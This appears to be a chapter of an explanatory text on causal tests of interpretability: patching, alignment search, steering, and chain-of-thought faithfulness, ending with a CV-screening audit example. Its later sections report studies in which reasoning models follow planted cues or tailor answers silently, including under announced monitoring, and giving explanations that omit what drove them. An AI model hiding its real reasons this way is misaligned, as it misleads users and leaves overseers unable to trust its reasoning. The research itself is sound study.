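| a + b | 13 |
| a only | 9 |
| b only | 10 |
| c only | 12 |
| The final sum | 19 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If 870 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 87%. This figure also depends on the choice of inputs. If the source were (2, 1, 9), S would be 3 in both runs and the algorithm would predict no change, so swapping neurons that hold nothing relevant would count as a match.

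### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons in the adding network hold

n1 = 0.8S − 0.6c

n2 = 0.6S + 0.8c

and the output is 0.2n1 + 1.4n2, which equals S + c. With the same two inputs as before, swapping n1 alone gives 6.4 and swapping n2 alone gives 18.6. Neither is 13, so a search through single neurons would miss S. But the combination 0.8n1 + 0.6n2 is exactly S. Setting this combination to 10 and keeping the combination that holds c changes the neurons to 6.2 and 8.4, and the output is 13.

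Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual version:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Multiply the layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and may reflect) them into new coordinates.
3. Swap the chosen coordinates between a source run and a base run, convert the result back to the original coordinates and let the network finish.
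4. Adjust the matrix to bring the outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, and repeat with many pairs of inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the accuracy on pairs that were not used in training.

The chosen coordinates form a subspace, which is a single direction if there is only one coordinate. The search trains the matrix to produce the right outputs, so it may find a subspace that works for reasons unrelated to the model's ordinary computation.

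### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how this can happen. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3, which equals x. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries x from input to output.

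If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the sum h1 + h2 from a run on x = 5, the sum has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase equally between h1 and h2. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, as if the patched direction carried x, but the patch produces it by activating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

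They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small using the task from the previous section, in which the model must choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. One search covered the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which matters little for this task according to earlier work. The other covered the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

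The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later computation ignores. (For the residual stream, this means the part that the three name mover heads ignore.)

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
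| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The effect of the MLP direction depends mostly on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular names does not explain the difference. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

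Makelov and colleagues also show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP, and that the intervention stops working when the direction's disconnected part is removed. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these directions are real features of how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion can also reject a good direction. In the tiny network, for example, h3 obviously carries x, but if we remove the disconnected part of the h3 direction and patch along what remains, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

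That calculation leaves a shorter direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length before patching, and the output is then 5. But the misleading direction h1 + h2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction affects this network's single output, and that direction is what remains in both cases. So the tiny network shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but the proposed test can't detect it there.

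The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues consider the search for a direction to have failed if the direction it finds flips only 4.2% of answers, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% right on this task. They also say that the preference measure can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that removes half of the preference could matter in combination with others.

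Makelov's team trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. According to the reply, such a direction is likely to overfit and matches only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer". A useful test would train on many facts and evaluate on different ones.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, their direction in the residual stream had an interchange accuracy of about 70%, and the one in the MLP had about 4%. They disagree mainly about what a successful patch means. If a patch activates a dormant pathway, changing that place in the model works even though the model doesn't normally use it. Someone who needs to show that the model normally uses a place should also patch the whole component and remove the disconnected part of the direction.

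### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search usually considers only rotations, which assumes that networks encode variables as directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some variables may have a more complicated encoding. But Sutter and colleagues prove that without any limit on the map between network and algorithm, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

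- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with texts of finite length.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

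The adding network shows roughly why this is true. Suppose someone claims that it first computes b + c instead of a + b. Each input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover a, b and c from them and then add b and c itself. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. The claim therefore passes every test, even though the map is adding b and c rather than the network.

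The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the task of choosing the right name. The map reached almost perfect interchange accuracy even for randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. With rotations, accuracy roughly tracked how well the model had learned the task during training.

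In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether both pairs were equal or both were unequal. With rotations, the intermediate results seemed easier to find in early layers than in the last one. The more flexible maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the type of map. However, for an algorithm that simply carries the first input forward, the flexible maps' accuracy stayed at about 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

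One response is to use only rotations when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable as a direction. This avoids the trivial result, but it can miss variables encoded in other ways. Sutter and colleagues think the success of rotations in trained models plausibly supports the assumption of a directional encoding, but they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

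Another response is to require that the map work on new material, as Wu and colleagues had asked of Makelov's team. When Sutter's team used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, as a lookup table would. A map that had found a general variable should still work. This is a strong practical check, but Sutter's team do not offer it as a complete solution, because their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Another control is to run the same search on a randomised network.

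To interpret a high interchange accuracy, a developer therefore also needs to know the type of map, the map's score on a random network, and how much the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

### Steering towards a concept

Developers can also adjust a trait by steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a direction w to a layer's activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

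The strength α determines how hard they push. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding w for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B. It tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text and whether it could make the model write about it.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

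score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives 0. So a method cannot score well if its answers are about bridges when the user asked for a recipe.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
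| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering the model. Using labelled texts to choose sparse autoencoder features greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. Detecting a concept from a direction is therefore poor evidence that pushing the model in that direction will produce the concept. Prompting steered best, and it needs no explanation of the model's internals.

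In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabeled features using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as baseball. They kept features that were active mainly in posts with one tag and seemed likely to affect the output. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but scored below prompting.

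The new method keeps only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, while *AxBench* fixed its concepts in advance. Its results are therefore good evidence that some features can steer well, but weaker evidence that a developer will find one for the trait they want. Jørgensen and Hansen also consider prompting a demanding comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions, but that matters little to a developer who can simply write a prompt.

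Both studies include a basic test of transfer. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. Both halves came from the same collection, so the test does not show how steering works in other settings, such as long conversations. They also found that, with every steering method, the model followed the user's instructions less well as the steering strength increased.

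The ratings would miss many other side effects. Steering a model towards truthfulness might make it refuse more questions or do worse at arithmetic, and a developer would have to test for these separately. CounterFact's paraphrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects are a useful pattern for such tests, but they miss some failures. ROME edits work in one direction only, so changing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. Someone who edits the Space Needle's location to Paris should therefore also ask the model which country the tower is in.

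## Testing a language model's stated reasons

Most people who use a language model can't edit its internals, but they can read its stated reasons. A user or reviewer may want to know whether those reasons produced the answer.

Language models can give reasons before or after they answer. Many write out their reasoning first, in what is called a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to make this text long and useful. The model computes its answer from all the text so far, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer. A user can also ask "Why did you choose B?" after the model has answered. Only this second kind of explanation is strictly post-hoc, and it can at best describe what produced the answer.

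Editing a chain of thought can show whether the answer depends on it. This test doesn't work for an explanation written after the answer, because editing the explanation can't change an answer the model has already given. Changing the question can be used to test both kinds of stated reasons.

### Planting a cue

The most common test adds a cue to the question and checks whether the model admits to following it:

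1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the stated reasons mention the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed the cues but gave plausible arguments that didn't mention them. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models. With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's effect in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. The figures for the Gemini and Qwen reasoning models were 68% and 47%.

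These rates depend heavily on the cue. In one test, a black square marked the right answer in earlier examples and then marked the suggested option. The rates fell to 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 35% for Gemini and 17% for Qwen. When the user objected to the first answer and asked "Are you sure?", almost no response acknowledged the effect. Models switch answers by chance in about 1–5% of cases, but the cues usually caused switches in 10–30%, so chance can't explain most of the unacknowledged switches.

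*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods. The first asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

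| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
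| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

A model's score varies with the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scores 75% or 95% here and 59% in the earlier test, and Young cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues that put it at 39% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 25%. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, which probably made them easier to acknowledge. For the professor hint alone, scoring by the word search and panel gave 97.3%, while scoring by Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Many chains of thought apparently contained a mention of the professor but no statement that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

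Users are also less likely to see the hint mentioned if they read only the final answer. A separate word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In these tests the cue is part of the question, but AI agents also pick up information from emails, notes and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's leanings, for example in politics or ethics. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. A judge then looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, which is more than a mention. The rate of silent tailoring is

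share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision to do so, 20% of all answers follow it without saying so. In every model, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. So a cue test that uses only the user's message probably makes an agent look more open about its reasons than it is.

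Few comparable figures exist for the leading closed models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### What silence and mention show

If a cue changed the answer and the stated reasons leave it out, they omit a cause. But the reasons they do give may still have mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, because no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning:

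indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning from a run without the hint, and c_h is the reasoning from a run with it. Both terms use x, so only the reasoning can cause a difference between them.

For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers used only reasoning that didn't seem to mention the hint. The hint can lead the model to write an argument for B, which then makes B more likely. The argument helped to produce the answer, but a reader still doesn't learn why the model argued for B. The researchers' judge also missed about two-thirds of real mentions, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

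Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain themselves many times. For Gemma 3 4B, at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor in almost 90% of cases, which they take as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. This offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one explanation, because even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time.

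When a model's explanation mentions a cue, the mention may be true, but it doesn't show that the explanation draws on whatever produced the answer. A chain of thought can mention the cue and then reach the same answer for other reasons. A model that explains its answer afterwards still has the whole prompt as input, so it can infer the cue's likely influence from the text, as a person reading the same prompt could.

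### Editing the chain of thought

Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested chains of thought more directly in 2023 by cutting them short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing steps, which tests whether the model needs its reasoning, from inserting an error, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. The difficulty of the task matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer.

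The largest edit test among these studies is a benchmark by Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. It has 7,186 problems in seven tasks, each with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, which OpenAI's o3 wrote. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record which answer its reasoning supports and which answer it gives.
2. Run it again with the flawed argument already in place at the start of its chain of thought, and let it continue.
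3. Compare the two runs.

A model passes on a problem if it meets two conditions, stance consistency and causal influence. Stance consistency means that, in both runs, each part of the output supports the same answer as the part before it or points out what was wrong with that part. Causal influence means that the flawed argument changed the position of the later reasoning, the final answer, or both. The test counts only problems where the argument opposed the model's original position, since otherwise no change would be expected.

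Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7% of these problems. The table gives pass rates for six of the models on three of the seven tasks and on all seven combined.

| Model | Code | Maths | Legal decisions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 47.9% | 89.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 80.4% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.0% | 32.6% | 91.0% | 64.2% |
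| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 38.0% | 48.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.0% | 16.1% | 39.6% | 27.5% |
| Magistral-Small | 12.3% | 7.0% | 45.4% | 26.1% |
| All twelve models | 24.2% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 50.3% |

The averages for the other four tasks (logic, tables, paper reviews and reading comprehension) were between 52% and 58%. Most failures were inconsistencies in the second run. A typical one is the silent correction, in which the model follows the flawed argument and then gives the right answer without identifying the flaw.

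Training seems to matter more than size. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers. Adding it to training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one family of 7-billion-parameter models and from 61% to 51% in another. After the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, accuracy was almost unrelated to the pass rate.

Under this definition, however, a careful model could score badly, especially in maths and code, where errors are easier to prove. Suppose a model reads the planted argument, openly identifies the mistake and returns to its original answer. Its position hasn't changed, so by the formula the argument had no causal influence and the model fails. The score measures how often a planted argument leads the model to a coherent but different position. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's own reasoning produced its original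 answer.

Reviewers also can't run this test on every model. Han and colleagues found that providers of closed models often block edits to the chain of thought. When the researchers supplied the flawed argument in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's words.

### Whether a later explanation draws on the cue

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation, which may reuse what drove the answer or may only produce a reason that fits it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets a standard for distinguishing the two. The test replaces the model's internal representation of one cue with that of a different cue. The explanation has causal access to the original cue if this replacement moves it towards the new cue, and does so more than a matched intervention that carries no information about which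 cue is present.

The comparison is necessary because almost any edit to a network changes its output. If the swap moves the explanation by 10 units and the matched edit moves it by 7, only 3 units can be due to the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh requires the matched edit to reproduce clearly less than half of the swap's effect, so this result would fail.

The experiments used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B) choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively.

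Eftekharizadeh looked for causal access in three ways. Each gave a promising number that did not hold up in the main models:

- **Finding the components that matter.** The highest-scoring components recovered 1.85 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components of the same kind, short of the factor of 2 set in advance.
- **Activation patching.** Copying states from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. States from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations of any kind.
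- **Editing a direction.** The option that the cue named was easy to read from the activations, and the fitted directions explained 94–97% of the relevant variation on new questions. Removing or swapping the activations along these directions had very little effect on the explanation.

The largest effect of such an edit, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the shift that comes from changing the cue in the prompt. This was larger than the effect of random directions with similar geometry. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of it, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. A researcher who had compared the edit only with random directions would have accepted the result.

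A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard when its activations along the direction were swapped for those of the other cue. The effect was about 0.05% as large as that of actually changing the cue. The swap altered the activations roughly three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random control did, which could explain why it had more effect than they did.

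The cue does have some influence on the explanation, because changing it in the prompt shifts the explanation's next-word probabilities. The edits at a single position captured almost none of that influence. Some of it may arise because the new cue contradicts the answer that the model has to explain. The models are also small, and the study switched off the chain of thought in the Qwen models. The study still shows convincingly that finding the cue in a model's activations is poor evidence that its explanation uses the cue.

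### Comparing cited and measured influences

A reviewer without access to a model's internals can still change each part of a question and compare the effects on the answer with the reasons the model gives. This test needs no planted cue, so it can reveal what influences the model's answers to questions people really ask.

In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

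To do this systematically, the researchers have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then compute two numbers for each concept:

- The measured effect is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities before and after the change (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are the same).
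- The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

On 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models, and all three models are old. The individual mismatches are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

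Another question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the one who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The references to wealth had apparently made it more cautious, but its explanations did not mention this.

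A model can score high despite an omission of this kind. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37). They cited wealth only 2% of the time, although its effect was 0.28. A reviewer concerned about discrimination should therefore look at the effect of wealth directly and not rely on the correlation. The reviewer should also check the rewritten questions for unintended changes, as in tests of reward models.

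### When a useful account is enough

One objection to all these tests is that a written account can be useful without matching the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly agree. They would keep using a chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but they argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

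Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found the result. But a rejected job applicant wants to know why they were rejected. "The other candidate has better problem-solving skills" may be true and relevant, but it doesn't answer that question if the decision was based on gender.

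Monitoring lies in between, because a monitor needs the text only to make bad behaviour easier to detect. Gema and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-5.6-Luna to pick out answers that a model had tailored to a user's preferences. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time. Seeing the chain of thought added only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

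A tailored opinion is hard to catch by monitoring a model's chain of thought, since the model can produce one without any written reasoning. A plan with many dependent steps is harder to carry out without writing some of it down. Chains of thought should therefore be more useful for catching complicated misbehaviour than for revealing a simple bias, which is easier to find by changing the question.

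## Choosing a causal test for a use case

A marker on an X-ray, an entry in a loan file and an attention head in GPT-2 require different experiments, but planning each one involves the same choices. The table lists these choices for the six cases. The last column gives the error most likely to let a false explanation pass the test.

| Decision | Claim needed | Rung | What to change | Replacement value | Main control | Likely false pass |
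|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital decides whether to use an X-ray classifier | The output depends on a marker | 3 for one image, 2 for a test set | The marker | A marker from another X-ray | Random patches of the same size | Damage to the image changes the output, whatever the region contained |
| A refused applicant decides what to contest or change | The model would have approved a different file | 3 | Entries in the file | Values that the model approves | A rerun on a later version of the model | The altered file passes, but the applicant's real actions would produce another file |
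| A developer decides whether to train on a reward model's scores | An attribute raises the score on average | 2 | One attribute of an answer | A rewritten answer | A second rewrite that reverses the first | The rewriter adds facts or headings along with the attribute |
| A researcher decides whether to rely on a claimed circuit | These heads produce the behaviour and no others do | 2 on average, 3 for one sentence | Heads outside the circuit, then subsets inside it | Average output on similar sentences | Random circuits of the same size | The circuit matches the model's output but leaves out backup heads |
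| A developer decides where to edit a fact or monitor a trait | The model normally uses this place | 2 | The internal state at that place | The state from another run | Equally good edits at random places | The edit activates a dormant pathway |
| A reviewer decides whether to believe a stated reason | The reason influenced the answer | 2 on average, 3 for one question | A cue or fact in the question | A different cue or fact | Repeated runs with no change | The model infers a plausible reason from the prompt after answering |

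Most of the controls repeat the disturbance without the content that supposedly matters. For example, a random patch leaves a seam on the X-ray but contains no letter, and a second rewrite tidies the text as much as the first. If the control has as large an effect as the real change, the content probably didn't cause the effect.

Use cases differ in their goals and in access to the model. A developer who only wants more truthful answers can use any change that produces them, but a hospital has to know what the classifier relies on now. An applicant refused a loan depends on the lender to run the model, and only someone with the weights can patch an internal state.

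A question on a higher rung does not always need a harder experiment. The applicant's question is on the third rung, but answering it takes only one run of the lending model. Estimating the reward model's average effect, which is on the second rung, takes many rewritten answers.

### The steps

1. Name the decision and the person who will make it, and write down what they would do after each possible result. If every result leads to the same action, there is no need for the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that a system may need no explanation at all if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have tested it so thoroughly in practice that they trust it.

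2. Write the claim as an estimand. State which output matters, what changes, and whether the claim is about one case or an average. "Debug the model" is too vague. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, narrow it down to whether an object detector reports a tennis racket because it sees a player. One estimand for this is the average change in the racket score when someone edits the player out of the photograph and leaves the racket in.

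3. Pick the variable and the place to change it. Define the variable so that another person could apply the definition to new cases. Change the input unless the decision is about the model's internal parts, for example which layer to edit.

4. Pick the replacement values and the population of cases. A good replacement removes the thing in question and keeps everything else. The population should match the cases that the decision covers. Look at individual results as well as the average.

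5. List the rival explanations and add a control for each. The disturbance itself may have changed the output, another attribute may have changed along with the intended one, or a second component may do the same job. If an algorithm searched for the explanation, run the same search on a randomised model.

6. Fix the pass mark before seeing any results. Base it on the smallest effect that would change the decision, and choose the number of cases to match.

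7. Repeat the test under deployment conditions, with the same kinds of users, documents and tools. A new version of the model needs a new test.

### When a rung 1 check is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. Google's engineers have built probes to monitor Gemini models in use, and Joshi and colleagues present the paper about them as an example of careful wording. It reports where the probes work and where they fail to generalise, without claiming that Gemini uses what they detect. A probe that flags dangerous requests can do its job even if the model doesn't use that information, as long as the probe's output still correlates with dangerous requests. The engineers can check this on fresh labelled examples. The correlation is less likely to hold if people learn to evade the probe, or if developers train the model against it.

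Quick checks are also a good way to decide which causal test to run. For example, a heat map may suggest a shortcut, and a difference between two groups' average scores may suggest a bias. Chen, Li and colleagues recommend trying ordinary diagnostics before any explanation method. They cite a study of people making decisions with AI advice, in which showing the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanations.

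### A model that screens job applications

Suppose a company's model scores CVs, and the company invites everyone who scores at least 20. Nobody there knows it, but the score works out as

score = 4 × years of relevant experience − 8 × g

where g is 1 if the CV shows a career gap of more than a year and 0 otherwise. The model sees names and pronouns but ignores them. A woman with six years of experience and a gap scores 24 − 8 = 16, so the company rejects her. She, a discrimination auditor and the engineer who has to repair the model all want an explanation.

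| Step | Applicant | Auditor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to contest the rejection | Whether the company may keep using the model | What to change in the model |
| Estimand | Her score if her CV showed no gap | Average change in score when a CV's gender changes, and average points each group loses to gaps | Average gap penalty left after the repair |
| Rung | 3 | 2, plus a count of gaps (rung 1) | 2 |
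| What to change | The gap in her CV | Names, pronouns and other signs of gender, then the gap | Components that detect gaps |
| Replacement value | Continuous employment, with the same relevant experience | Matching signs of another gender | Their state on the same CV without the gap |
| Control | A rewording that keeps the gap | One woman's name for another's | Equally large changes to other components |
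| Pass mark | A score of 20 | A difference under half a point in every type of job | Under half a point left for every way of showing a gap, with other scores unchanged |
| Deployment conditions | The version that rejected her | Real applications for every type of job | New CVs in all common layouts |

For the applicant, one rerun is enough. Without the gap she would have scored 24, so the gap made the difference. A seventh year of experience would also have changed the outcome, since 28 − 8 = 20. This correctly explains her rejection, but it doesn't show discrimination, because a man with the same CV would have lost the same 8 points.

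In the auditor's first test, changing the gender on a CV has no effect, and the company could truthfully report this. But if 30% of women's CVs and 10% of men's show a gap, women lose 2.4 points on average and men 0.8. The auditor can establish this by measuring the penalty for a gap and counting the CVs that have one, without knowing why more women's CVs do. Whether the difference is discrimination depends on the auditor's definition, and perhaps on whether gaps predict poor work, which no experiment on the model can show.

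The auditor also needs separate results for each type of job. If a model gave women 3 points more for nursing jobs and 3 points fewer for engineering jobs, the effects would average zero over equal numbers of each, but some women would lose an interview because of their gender. If the effects on individual CVs had a standard deviation of 4 points, the auditor would need about 246 CVs per type of job to measure each average to within half a point.

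Suppose the engineer's model has one component that responds to the words "career break" and another that responds to dates that leave a year unaccounted for, and the penalty applies if either is active. On test CVs that contain the words but no dates, disabling the first component removes the whole penalty, so the repair seems to work. But if only 20% of the CVs with gaps are like this, the other 80% still lose 8 points. Disabling both components might do more harm, because the model may also use the second to count years of experience.

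The engineer could retrain the model instead, and then wouldn't need to know where it detects gaps. But the auditor would have to repeat both tests, since the new model might penalise something related, such as part-time work.

So women can still lose more points than men even if the applicant gets a correct explanation, the model passes the gender swap, and the engineer's repair passes its test on badly chosen CVs.

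### Why a correct explanation may not help

Telling a recruiter that the model deducts 8 points for a career gap helps only if the recruiter then makes better decisions. To find out, someone has to study recruiters. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. Recruiters would screen actual applications with and without the explanations, and the researchers would count the mistakes they catch.
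- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and a simpler task. Volunteers might read an explanation and predict whether the model would invite the applicant.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a stand-in for quality.

A causal test that experiments only on the model belongs to the last level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the stand-in is good. For the first level, they recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones written by people.

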